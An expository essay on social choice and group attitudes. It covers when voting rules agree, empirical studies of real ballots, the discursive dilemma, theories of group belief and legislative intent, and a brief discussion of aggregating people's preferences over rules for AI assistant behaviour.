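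In Mackie's profile, A has the most first places but the fewest placings in the top two. If eight of A's supporters moved B above A, A would have 32 first places, B 33 and C 35, while their placings in the top two would stay at 40, 100 and 60. A would then have fewer of both than either rival, so every scoring rule would put A last. B and C would remain unranked against each other, because C would have more first places and B more placings in the top two. The agreement test is meant to find partial preferences like this one, which would let an official discard A without knowing how to choose between B and C.

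### How many rankings can one profile produce?

Saari's 2008 article gives an example in which any of three candidates can win, depending on how many points a second place earns. Eleven members of a university department rank three candidates for chair. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. A first place earns 1 point, a second place earns *s* points, where *s* is between 0 and 1, and a third place earns none. A therefore has 5 points, B has 2 + 7*s* and C has 4 + 4*s*. A wins when *s* is below 1/4, C wins when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and B wins when it is above 2/3. Different values of *s* give seven rankings, four of them without ties.

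Saari proved that, with *n* candidates, one profile can produce up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)! rankings without ties, depending on the points given for each place on a ballot. That is 4 of the 6 possible rankings for three candidates and 3,265,920 of the 3,628,800 for ten. With four or more candidates, there is a profile for which each candidate can finish in any position from first to last, depending on the points.

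These are maximums. Saari and Maria Tataru calculated a probability of 0.69 that the choice of points affects the ranking in close contests between three candidates. They assumed a very large electorate in which each of the six rankings is equally common on average, which resembles the evenly mixed electorate that Mackie thought misleading.

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, found a stronger result for approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of. In their example with fifteen voters, six rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. If each voter may approve of one or two candidates, A gets 6 votes, B gets between 5 and 9, and C gets between 4 and 15. Five of the six group rankings without ties are possible without anyone changing their order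 of preference or voting insincerely. They also proved that all six are possible for some other combinations of voters' rankings.

They call such a system "completely indeterminate", but some of the apparent indeterminacy may be our ignorance. A ranking does not show where a voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. If the fifteen voters have such lines, we could ask where they are, and approval voting would then give one result. If a voter has no line and approves of one candidate or two on a whim, there was nothing for us to find out.

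### Who decides which rules are admissible?

The agreement test gives an answer only after someone has supplied the set of admissible rules. For Mackie's 100 voters, four familiar rules give these rankings, with instant runoff ranking the candidates by how long they survive:

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Plurality | A, C, B |
| Instant runoff | C, A, B |
| Pairwise majority | B, C, A |
| Borda count | B, C, A |

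The four rules don't all agree on the order of any two options. If we drop plurality, the other three agree that C is above A. If we also drop instant runoff, the remaining two agree on the whole ranking, with B first. But someone who counted only plurality and instant runoff as reasonable would conclude that the group determinately ranks B last.

An official who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the rules. It helps to fix the set of rules before looking at the members' rankings, though somebody must still defend the choice. Agreement across a wide variety of rules is impressive because any one of them could have broken it. For the same reason, it is easy to manufacture disagreement by adding an eccentric rule. If we included, for each member, a rule that lets that member decide everything, the group would prefer one option to another only when every member did.

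Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that social choice theorists do not agree on a best rule, so there is no expert consensus to settle the matter.

Saari rejects Riker's view that the choice is subjective and argues for the Borda count. His 1999 article splits a profile into parts that affect different rules. One part contains pairs of opposite ballots, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. These ballots cancel out in head-to-head contests, but a scoring rule gives A and C one point each and B 2*s* points, which is a tie only under the Borda count, where *s* = 1/2. Another part contains three ballots that form a cycle. Every scoring rule treats the three as a tie, but under pairwise majority each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. Saari thinks both sets of ballots should cancel out, and the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which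 they always do.

In Mackie's profile, cancelling 35 of the A, B, C ballots against the 35 C, B, A ballots leaves 5 for A, B, C and 25 for B, C, A. B now wins under all four rules in the table, which is a serious argument that the group prefers B. A supporter of plurality can reply that two voters with opposite rankings do not simply cancel. Neither voter's favourite is B, so if the purpose of the vote is to register favourites, B should get nothing from them. Saari's argument is strong for anyone who thinks a whole ranking should count, but people can also correctly use "the town prefers" to mean "more people's favourite".

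The boundary of the admissible set may be vague. If it is unclear whether plurality belongs in the set, it is unclear whether the 100 voters determinately prefer C to A. Applying the test would then require a further test for which rules are admissible, and an exact cutoff would look as arbitrary as an exact height for "tall".

### A best option that is no option in particular

Each of the four rules picks a winner from Mackie's profile, so "One of the candidates is the group's favourite" is true on every rule and therefore true by the test. But none of A, B and C is determinately the group's favourite.

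Supervaluationists accept the same result for other vague words. Suppose 10,001 men stand in a row, where the first has no hairs and each man after him has one more hair than the man before. Wherever we draw the line for baldness, there is a last bald man, so "there is a last bald man" is true, even though we can't truly say of any particular man that he is the last.

A supervaluationist can say that a group has a favourite even when no single option comes first on every precise reading of "favourite". This means only that each reading yields a favourite. Many people find the claim hard to believe, and for groups it can mislead. A council that hears "the town has a favourite" may commission research to discover which option it is, when it needs to know whether any option comes first on every reading. For Mackie's voters, none does. Ignorance has the same pattern, since a person can know that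 one of ten keys opens a door without knowing which one. So the claim that a group has a favourite does not show whether the favourite is unknown or indeterminate.

The result also depends on requiring every rule to pick a winner. In the 34, 33 and 33 cycle, pairwise majority gives no overall winner. If that outcome is admissible, "some option is best" is false under pairwise majority and true under other rules, so it is indeterminate. This conclusion seems closer to what people would ordinarily say about such a group.

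### When one rule has authority

If one rule correctly identifies the group's preference, the group can have a preference even when reasonable rules disagree. Suppose Saari is right about the Borda count. Then the 100 voters prefer B, and the plurality result, A, is a mistake. Agreement would still be a useful sign for someone who didn't know which rule was correct, as long as the correct one was among the rules compared. Disagreement would show only that we needed to work out which rule was correct before we could identify the preference.

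A group may also adopt a rule. If the 100 voters belong to a club whose constitution prescribes instant runoff, the club has chosen C once it holds the vote. The club then has a corporate attitude in favor of C, even if other rules would have produced a different winner. It is less clear that the constitution determines what the members prefer in aggregate. A member can say "the club picked C, though most of us would rather have had B" without contradicting herself, since 65 of the 100 prefer B to C.

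Perhaps the members could choose the rule that defines their aggregate preference. Berker and colleagues cite research showing that voters often favour whichever rule helps their own candidate. In Mackie's example, plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B and instant runoff elects C. If his voters chose among these rules in this way, the 40 would rank them plurality, Borda, instant runoff; the 35 would rank them instant runoff, Borda, plurality; and the 25 would rank them Borda, instant runoff, plurality. This is the original profile with rules in place of candidates. Choosing the rule earlier, before anybody knew whom it would help, would avoid this problem and give a better reason to treat the rule's result as the members' aggregate preference.

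### Rules as estimates of a true ranking

One approach treats every conflict between rules as ignorance. Condorcet assumed that the options have a true order and that each voter has a fixed chance of ranking any pair correctly. He then looked for the order that makes the observed votes most likely, and solved the problem for two and three options. H. Peyton Young later extended the solution to any number of options. He showed that the best estimate is the ranking chosen by John Kemeny's rule, which is the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters.

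Suppose each of Mackie's voters has a 60 percent chance of ordering a pair correctly. Their ballots contain 300 pairwise judgments. The ranking B, C, A matches 185 of them, and the next best, B, A, C, matches 165. Each additional match makes the votes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely, so they are about 3,300 times as likely if the true order is B, C, A as they are if it is B, A, C. In the 34, 33 and 33 cycle, A, B, C matches 168 judgments and two other rankings match 166 each. The votes are then only 2.25 times as likely under A, B, C as under either of the other two. On this reading, a cycle is weak evidence about the true order, and more voters could strengthen it.

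The best voting rule for estimating a group's view depends on what errors we assume voters make, so two rules may conflict because they rely on different assumptions. Berker and colleagues report that many attractive voting rules do not give the most likely estimate under any such assumption.

The reading suits matters of fact, such as the safety of the bridge designs, but the 40 people who rank A first are not mistaken about what they want. Berker and colleagues warn that assuming a true ranking may be a fundamental mistake where people legitimately disagree, and give AI alignment as an example. Condorcet's model can treat an indeterminate group ranking as an unknown one only because it assumes that a true ranking exists.

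### Choosing the most repeatable rule

Berker and colleagues propose Aggregation by Consistency, a method for choosing a rule without needing a true ranking. Given a set of acceptable rules, it splits the voters at random into two groups and applies each rule to both. It then counts how many pairs of options the two results put in opposite orders, with a half-point penalty for ties. After many splits, it picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement. The rules must treat all voters and all options alike, because otherwise a rule that always returned the same ranking would win.

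In one of their examples, a third of the voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*; a third rank them *a*, *c*, *b*; and a third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Plurality gives a clear order, but a rule that favors options with fewer last places produces a three-way tie. If at least two voters hold each ranking, the expected disagreement is at most 1.3125 for plurality and at least 1.5 for the last-place rule, so the method chooses plurality.

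The method also has some good general properties. If every voter's ranking is reversed, it picks the reverse of the scoring rule it picked before. If only first places carry any information, it picks plurality. However, it can choose the same rule for two separate groups and a different rule for the two combined. Moving an option up some ballots can also lower its final position, because the method may switch rules in response. Berker and colleagues prove that a method that has these good properties and treats voters alike cannot avoid these faults.

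They tested the method on artificial and real data. When they generated rankings from a known true order, the most repeatable rule also came closest to that order. For 119 proposals to use a telescope, averaging the reviewers' scores gave more repeatable rankings than using the highest score. They also studied 25 local elections in the United States that used instant runoff. In 21 of them, some rule gave identical rankings in both halves of every split they tried, but the rule differed between elections. Instant runoff was the least repeatable rule in a few elections.

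A repeatable rule is valuable when the voters are a sample. If 10 reviewers stand in for a whole profession, a ranking that would change with a different 10 is a poor guide to what the profession thinks. The case for the method is weaker when the voters are the entire group. For Mackie's 100 voters, a rough calculation gives an average disagreement of about 0.8 pairs for plurality, 0.4 for the Borda count and 0.05 for a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two options. The method would therefore choose the top-two rule, which ranks B first. But we already have all 100 ballots, so a supporter of A could accept that plurality would be less stable in a random half of the group and still ask why that matters to what the whole group prefers.

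## How often do voting rules agree on real ballots?

Examples like Mackie's 100 voters show that voting rules can conflict, but not how often they do. Researchers can find out by recounting real ranked ballots under several rules.

The American Psychological Association (APA) has been a good source of real ballots because thousands of its members rank five candidates, probably sincerely. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007) compared pairwise majority, the Borda count and plurality in four APA elections and found strong statistical support for a surprising degree of agreement among the three.

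Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, later studied 12 sets of APA ballots, each with five candidates and about 13,000 to 20,000 voters. They added four rules to the original three. Two were the single transferable vote, which works like instant runoff when there is one post to fill, and plurality with a runoff between the top two. The others were antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, and Coombs's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. The seven rules agreed closely, especially about the best and worst candidates, and there was almost no sign of a cycle. The agreement held in random samples of the ballots, even fairly small ones.

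This agreement is impressive for rules that reward such different things, but the ballots all come from a single professional body, whose members may have more in common than the voters in most electorates.

### Lap times, songs and cities

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) built 7,582 "elections" from sports results, music charts and published rankings. In one dataset, each lap of a Formula 1 race is a ballot that ranks the drivers by speed. In another, each ballot ranks cities by one indicator of the quality of life. Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 elections from each dataset, each with 15 options and 30 complete rankings. They then compared plurality, plurality with a runoff, instant runoff, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which scores an option by its pairwise wins minus its losses.

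The least similar pair of rules, Borda and plurality, picked the same winner in 74 percent of elections. The most similar pair, instant runoff and plurality with a runoff, did so in 96 percent.

In 86 percent of the elections, one option beat every other head-to-head, making it a Condorcet winner, and each rule usually picked it. Without a Condorcet winner, agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair of rules but one. The exception was instant runoff and plurality with a runoff, which have similar procedures and still agreed 82 percent of the time. The three rules that start by counting first choices tended to agree with one another, as did Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ranking.

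The city rankings were the hardest case. Only 37 percent of those elections had a Condorcet winner, and plurality picked it less than half the time.

The other 14 percent of elections include the 8 percent of all elections in which some option lost to no rival but tied with at least one, which can easily happen with 30 voters. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to another. Those elections must contain a cycle, because if you start with any option on a finite list and keep moving to one that beats it, you will eventually return to an option you have already visited.

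### Why public elections and online polls differ

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in public elections and in polls from a free online voting service. Their American figures include 28 APA elections.

| Ballots | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American elections | 538 | 99.63% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |
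| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 9 | 33 |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner, but they suggest that part of the gap arises because small groups tie more often. If two options are equally popular and each vote is like a coin toss, 34 voters will split evenly about 14 percent of the time, and 70,794 voters about 0.3 percent of the time. A tie for the lead leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle, so the 26 percent of online polls without one is not a measure of how often cycles occur.

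Small groups also have narrower majorities, which one or two people can reverse. An option in a list of nine has to beat eight rivals, compared with four in a list of five.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. After turning the ratings into rankings, they found one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented voters. Among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle.

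Their explanation is that preferences over parties are roughly single-peaked on a left-right scale, which makes cycles unlikely even when many voters don't fit the pattern.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows how strong this effect can be. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. A cycle was less likely than these narrow margins might suggest, because reversing both results while D66 still beat GreenLeft would have taken extra respondents who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 did.

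A close result can leave the winner unknown without making it indeterminate. In the survey from Germany's 2013 election, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 to 772. When Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents 10,000 times, the Condorcet winner was the Social Democrats in about a quarter of the samples and the Christian Democrats in the rest. If pairwise majority is the right rule, a larger survey should settle which party German voters preferred.

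### A Condorcet winner can lose under other rules

In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, three voting rules give three different winners. Instant runoff, the rule in force, elected Bob Kiss. Plurality would have elected Kurt Wright. A Condorcet rule would have elected Andy Montroll, who would have beaten each rival head-to-head.

Voting rules also disagree about the 2022 special election for Alaska's U.S. House seat. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) gives the number of ballots of each kind. Mary Peltola had 75,756 first places, Sarah Palin 59,010 and Nick Begich 53,834. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin. On the same ballots, Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by 87,989 to 79,434 and Palin by 101,241 to 63,709. He also wins on Borda points. Plurality and instant runoff therefore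 choose Peltola, while pairwise majority and Borda choose Begich. All four rules rank Peltola above Palin but disagree about every other pair, so by the agreement test the voters' only determinate preference was for Peltola over Palin.

Such conflicts are more common than one might expect from the 99.63 percent figure. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 comparison by McCune and McCune, who found that most pairs of rules nearly always chose the same winner in American ranked-choice elections, but that plurality and one version of the Borda count did so only about 76 percent of the time. That is close to Boehmer and Schaar's 74 percent for the same two rules, although almost every American election has a Condorcet winner.

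In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 percent of cases. But the Condorcet winner came first in only 61 percent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, and in at most 82 percent of elections under other systems. For example, the Dutch party D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2017 with 12 percent of the vote. Some of this gap may reflect tactical voting rather than disagreement between rules.

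Instant runoff usually agrees with pairwise majority. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 real elections and found that the two agreed in the overwhelming majority. Even when instant runoff rejects the Borda winner, it seldom elects the candidate the Borda count ranks last. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, reduced elections to three candidates and looked for such cases. When they gave candidates a voter hadn't ranked an average score, they found none in 325 Australian and 401 American elections, and four in 1,128 Scottish ones.

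The amount of agreement also depends on which rules researchers compare. Todd and Volić examined 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Three established rules based on pairwise results agreed in all of them, apart from complications with ties. Todd and Volić's proposed new rule also uses pairwise results, but it matched the other three in only six elections.

### Ballots that stop early

Many voters rank only one or two candidates, which can make voting rules look more alike than they are. If every voter named just one candidate, plurality, instant runoff, pairwise majority and the Borda count would all elect the same person. Earlier simulations with complete rankings had found that pairwise methods chose much more moderate winners than instant runoff did. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated elections using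 American survey data and found that this difference largely disappeared when they included short ballots and other realistic behaviour. Some of the agreement between rules in public elections may therefore arise because voters left preferences off their ballots.

Short ballots can also create disagreement. The 2021 election for Minneapolis's second ward produced a rare cycle in which, head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. McCune and Wilson calculated Borda scores for these three candidates in three ways. When a ballot named only one of the three, the other two got no points each under the first method, half a point each under the second, and one point each under the third. Worlobah came last under the first method, Gordon under the second, and Arab under the third.

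As with approval voting, it matters whether those voters had further opinions they left off the ballot. If they did, the three scorings are different guesses about those opinions. Otherwise, picking a scoring means choosing a voting rule.

### Agreement below first place

Rules that agree on a winner may still rank the other candidates differently. Boehmer and Schaar compared the full rankings using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. Only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny's rule had average correlations above 0.5 with one another. For the city rankings, most pairs of rules produced unrelated orders.

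This is partly because plurality counts only first choices, and 30 first choices spread over 15 options contain very little information about the lower positions. Earlier studies, with fewer options and many more voters, found much closer agreement. Agreement between rules is therefore likely to be more useful to a town choosing one project than to a town ranking 15 projects and funding them in order until the money runs out.

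### Policy packages and rules for AI behaviour

American voters in these studies typically had about five candidates to choose from, and party labels or reputations often helped voters tell where each candidate stood. A group deciding on a package of policies, or on how an AI system should behave, may have far more options. Ten yes-or-no rules for an AI assistant can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is more than anyone would rank.

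Asking about each rule separately is easier, but it can mislead when people's views on one rule depend on another. Suppose an assistant could warn users before it gives risky advice, leave out the most dangerous details, or do both. A third of a group wants both measures, a third wants only the warning, and a third wants only the omission. Those who want only one measure think that doing both would make the assistant useless, and they rank that option last. Each measure has two-thirds support when people consider it separately, but doing both loses by two to one against every alternative, including doing nothing.

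There are theoretical reasons to expect more trouble here than in elections. Barbaro and Kurella note that when options differ in several respects, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if preferences have a kind of symmetry that real electorates are very unlikely to have. Ingham found this difficulty in dividing a budget. But in 83 percent of the elections Barbaro and Kurella studied, people's ratings took two or three dimensions to describe adequately, and cycles were still almost absent. Those surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates. A few options spread across several dimensions give majorities far fewer chances to form a cycle than a budget that a legislature can adjust by any amount.

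The city rankings may be the closest of these datasets to a choice between policy packages, because they contain many options and the criteria conflict. But they probably exaggerate the problem, because the "voters" are 12 indicators with no shared outlook, whereas people who disagree about AI may still share many concerns. If most people judge an assistant's rules mainly by how cautious they are, their preferences could be almost as orderly as those of voters who judge parties by how left-wing or right-wing they are.

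A developer could test whether voting rules agree by asking people to rank every package on a shortlist and then applying several rules to the rankings. Agreement would be good evidence about the packages on the list. But if the developer had cut 1,024 packages down to five, voters would never have compared most of the pairs on which the rules might have disagreed.

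## Does an organisation have a view on a question it never took up?

The voting rules compared so far summarise what individuals prefer. Firms, courts and legislatures also form views through their own procedures, such as board resolutions, judgments and acts. List calls these views corporate attitudes. They can differ from what most members think, so even a complete survey of a company's directors may not reveal the company's position. We can look for that position in the company's decisions, but they don't help with questions it has never decided.

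Procedures can also leave an organisation's view unsettled on a question it has considered at length, as a well-known example about a court shows.

### Three judges and two verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and she did it.

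| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to their own findings. But the majority's three answers, taken together, are inconsistent with the law that all three judges accept.

Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on the contract and on the defendant's conduct, then infers from the results that she is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on liability and finds her not liable by two to one. Both procedures use majority voting, and the judges' opinions are the same in each.

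The problem also arises outside courts. Philip Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma, and it has the same structure as a voting cycle. If the column headings are changed to "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C", the table describes three people who rank the options, from best to worst, A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule avoids the problem altogether. Suppose a group has to judge two independent claims and also whether both are true. No rule can do all of the following:

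- accept every combination of complete and consistent opinions
- treat the members alike
- decide each claim in the same way, using only the members' opinions about that claim
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

The premise-based procedure fails the third condition because it does not use the judges' views on liability. The conclusion-based procedure fails the fourth because the court never rules on the contract or the conduct.

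A court that has adopted one of these procedures has a definite view about liability once it has voted. Suppose a new tribunal has no rule for combining its judges' opinions. The judges have exchanged memos with the opinions in the table but haven't discussed how to combine them. Someone who reads the memos knows what each judge thinks about the whole case but can't work out what the tribunal thinks, because nothing makes either verdict the tribunal's own. The tribunal is like the mill, except that it can give itself a view by adopting a procedure.

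### Does a group hold whatever follows from its decisions?

Suppose the judges vote on the contract on Monday and on the defendant's conduct on Tuesday, and plan to vote on liability on Wednesday. By Tuesday night, the court's two findings imply that she is liable. If the court's rules make findings final, it must hold her liable. Otherwise, it can stay consistent either by holding her liable or by reopening one of the findings, and logic doesn't determine which. So it would be premature on Tuesday night to say that the court believes she is liable, especially when two of its three members think she isn't.

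The order of the votes also matters if every new ruling must fit the earlier ones. If the court votes on the contract and the conduct first, it must find her liable. If it votes on liability first, it rules that she is not liable. If it then votes on the contract, it rules that the contract forbade the action, so it must also rule that she didn't do it, although two of the judges think she did. If it votes on her conduct second instead, it must rule that the contract allowed the action, although two of the judges think the contract forbade it.

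Many consequences are less troublesome. If the town council bans commercial names on council property, and the footbridge is council property, the council has a position on the footbridge even if no councillor has thought about it. An officer could turn down a sponsor without calling a meeting.

Crediting an organisation with every view that follows logically from its decisions would go too far, though. A council with a century of by-laws has probably passed two that conflict. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so that council would hold every possible view. It is more sensible to credit an organisation only with the consequences that its officers would draw and act on in their ordinary work, because these guide its conduct much as an explicit decision would.

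### Beyond the agenda

Theorists call the questions on which a group forms judgments its agenda. The complete set of answers that List and Pettit required covers only the questions on the agenda, so a group can meet their requirement and have no view about anything else.

Suppose the council has no rule about commercial names and has never discussed the footbridge. But all nine councillors have privately made up their minds, and seven oppose selling the bridge's name. The council's standing orders require majority voting, so the council may seem to be against the sale already.

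The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would disagree. According to Shokri's *Group Belief*, she holds that a group believes something only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They make this commitment by openly expressing their readiness to let the belief stand as the group's, so that everyone knows the others are ready too. They are then answerable to one another, and a member who bluntly contradicts the group's belief deserves blame.

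Shokri illustrates her reasoning with ten friends who want to go camping. Each privately thinks Banff is the best place, but none knows that the others agree. If asked where the group wanted to go, any of them could reasonably reply that it hadn't decided yet. Gilbert also points out that two groups can have the same members and different beliefs. If the same experts sit on a modern art jury and a classical art jury, one jury may find a painting worthy of a prize while the other rejects it. The members' private opinions can't explain the difference.

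On Gilbert's account, the council has no view about the footbridge, even though we could safely predict the vote. This seems right for bodies that act by formal decision. For example, a jury has not yet convicted a defendant just because all twelve members privately think the defendant is guilty.

One difficulty is that most members of a large organisation never express readiness to accept most of its views. Raimo Tuomela's account avoids this by requiring joint acceptance only from the operative members, whose roles give them authority to settle the matter. The other members ought to go along with what the operative members accept.

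Shokri objects that neither commitment nor acceptance amounts to belief. Two chess players who need a second white queen may agree to use a captured black one, but neither comes to believe that it is white. On his own account, a group believes a claim only if enough members believe it on grounds connected with the group and also believe that most of the others do. He thinks a group of friends can come to believe that jeans are cool by spending time together, without deciding anything. The objection is a good one for a circle of friends, but it matters less for a court, whose ruling stands whether or not the judges believe it.

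List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives organisational structure a larger role. They treat an organisation as an agent if its structure enables it to form beliefs and goals and act on them fairly rationally. Members' attitudes contribute to the organisation's attitudes through its procedures, but the two need not match on every claim. Under the premise-based procedure, for example, the court holds the defendant liable although most of its judges do not.

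This account's implications for the seven councillors are less obvious, because "procedure" can mean either a mapping from votes to results or a set of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists define an aggregation rule as the mapping, not the instructions. The mapping for majority rule pairs seven votes to two with "against", whether or not anybody votes. The instructions in the council's standing orders, to propose a motion, debate it and count hands, give no result until somebody follows them. If a corporate attitude is a state that guides what the organisation does, the instructions seem to matter more, because officers can't act on a majority that nobody has registered.

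Hart (2017), in *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, more readily attributes views to groups whose members have equal standing. He imagines a steward, a rational agent whose only evidence is the honest testimony of all the members, and identifies the group's attitude with the set of attitudes the steward could rationally have. On this account, such a group could have a view about something it had never discussed, as long as the members' testimony bore on it. If the testimony rationally permitted several attitudes, the group's attitude would be the set of them all, much as on Levi's permissibility reading of a person's probabilities.

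Interpretivists hold that a group has a belief if attributing it is part of the best overall explanation of what the group does. Deborah Tollefsen adapted this approach from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who developed it for individuals. On this view, a firm that has delayed every faulty product for twenty years may value quality above punctuality even if its board has never compared the two.

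But two explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a brewery, a bookmaker and a tobacco company have each offered to rename the council's sports hall, and the council has refused them all. A dairy now offers to buy the name of the footbridge. Perhaps the council opposes all commercial names, or only links with harmful products. Either attitude explains the three refusals, but only the first gives a reason to refuse the dairy. We may just lack evidence, since a letter in the files might show that officers had encouraged a bakery to apply, which would favour the second explanation. If both explanations still fitted equally well given everything the council had done and was disposed to do, an interpretivist would have to say that no fact settles what it thinks about the dairy's offer.

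Gilbert's account and List and Pettit's fit courts and other bodies that act only through published decisions better than interpretivism does. Firms are harder cases, because much of what they do comes from habits that no meeting approved, and it would be odd to say that a firm has no attitude to something it has done consistently for twenty years.

### Can a legislature intend anything about a disputed point?

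Lawyers have argued about this problem for nearly a century under the name of legislative intent. When the wording of a statute is unclear, courts often ask what the legislature intended. According to MacCallum's *Legislative Intent*, Max Radin argued in 1930 that a genuine legislative intent is rare at best, and that even if one existed, nobody could discover it from the records of the proceedings.

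Radin's two claims correspond to indeterminate and unknown views, and James Landis replied to both in the same year. He distinguished two senses of intent, the meaning that legislators expect their words to have and the purpose they want the statute to achieve. He held that intent in at least the first sense usually exists, though not always, and that the records clearly show it when it does.

MacCallum found later supporters of both sides careless. Those who agreed with Radin stopped talking about intent but still referred to a statute's "purposes" and "policies", without showing that his arguments did not also apply to these. Some writers on Landis's side identified the legislature's intention with the "footprints" it leaves in the record, though these are at most evidence of the intention.

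He also showed that much of the difficulty would remain if the legislature had only one member. A lone legislator may have misunderstood a word in the draft, or the words may mean what she thought but fail to produce the results she hoped for. In the second case, a judge who stretches the words to achieve her purpose hides her mistake and departs from the meaning she expected them to have. So knowing a legislator's purpose doesn't always settle what she meant.

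In a 1992 article titled "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle restated Radin's doubts in terms of social choice theory. When majorities cycle, several different bills could each have defeated the existing law, and the one that passed may have won because of who controlled the agenda. Its supporters may also have had quite different reasons for voting for it. Shepsle concluded that it makes little sense to speak of what the legislature as a whole intended.

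Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction but thinks this explanation oversimplifies how people act together. He thinks Congress lacks a collective intention because it lacks the kind of delegation structure a corporation has. This would explain why a company can have a plan its directors never discussed, if they have put a manager in charge of the matter.

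Richard Ekins rejects the scepticism. In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), he argues that legislators share a standing plan to make law by voting on proposals that are open to all of them. When a majority passes a bill, the legislature's intention is the plan set out in that bill, and it doesn't depend on adding up the members' private aims. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* responds similarly to what it calls "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that groups like Congress act and make decisions, and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions.

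I think this reply works against Shepsle's general claim.

 

A law can express a definite plan even if a rival bill would have beaten it. But a legislature can intend to ban motor vehicles from a park without intending anything about a machine nobody had in mind. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, observes that several otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no subjective intention about the kind of difficult issue that typically reaches the courts.

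Radin and Landis may both have been largely right, because the cases that reach court aren't a random sample of a statute's uses. Most applications of a statute are so clear that nobody sues over them. Intended meaning could be common across all of a statute's uses, as Landis thought, but rare on the points that people dispute, as Radin thought.

Sometimes a legislature's silence is informative. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great importance. In *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, Postell discusses a version championed by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which rests on the claim that Congress does not intend to hide such large grants of power. If that claim is true, silence is good evidence that Congress granted no such power, but it is much weaker evidence if Congress is often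 vague about important matters.

### Scooters on the riverside path

An invented by-law shows how these arguments apply to a new situation. In 1988, a town council banned "motor vehicles" from the riverside path. The minutes record complaints about moped noise and near misses with walkers. The council did not ban bicycles. Electric scooters, which no councillor had seen in 1988, have since arrived. They have motors, but they are quiet and go about as fast as a bicycle.

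Electric wheelchairs were not in the minutes either, but they are an easy case. If someone had asked in 1988 whether the by-law should keep them out, every councillor would have said no, however the question came up. So it is reasonable to treat the council's plan as exempting them from the ban, even though nobody said so.

Scooters are a harder case because none of the councillors expected "motor vehicles" to include or exclude them, so there is no intended meaning to recover. The council's purpose doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how broadly we describe that purpose. Scooters are compatible with the aim of a quiet path but not with the aim of a path free of fast machines, although the council tolerated bicycles. Alexander, in *Fancy Theories of Interpretation Aren't*, lists this choice of generality among the standard objections to relying on intent, alongside unforeseen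 circumstances and the difficulty of combining many legislators' intentions. He defends intent and finds the objections boringly familiar, but a judge still needs a way to choose which description of the purpose to use.

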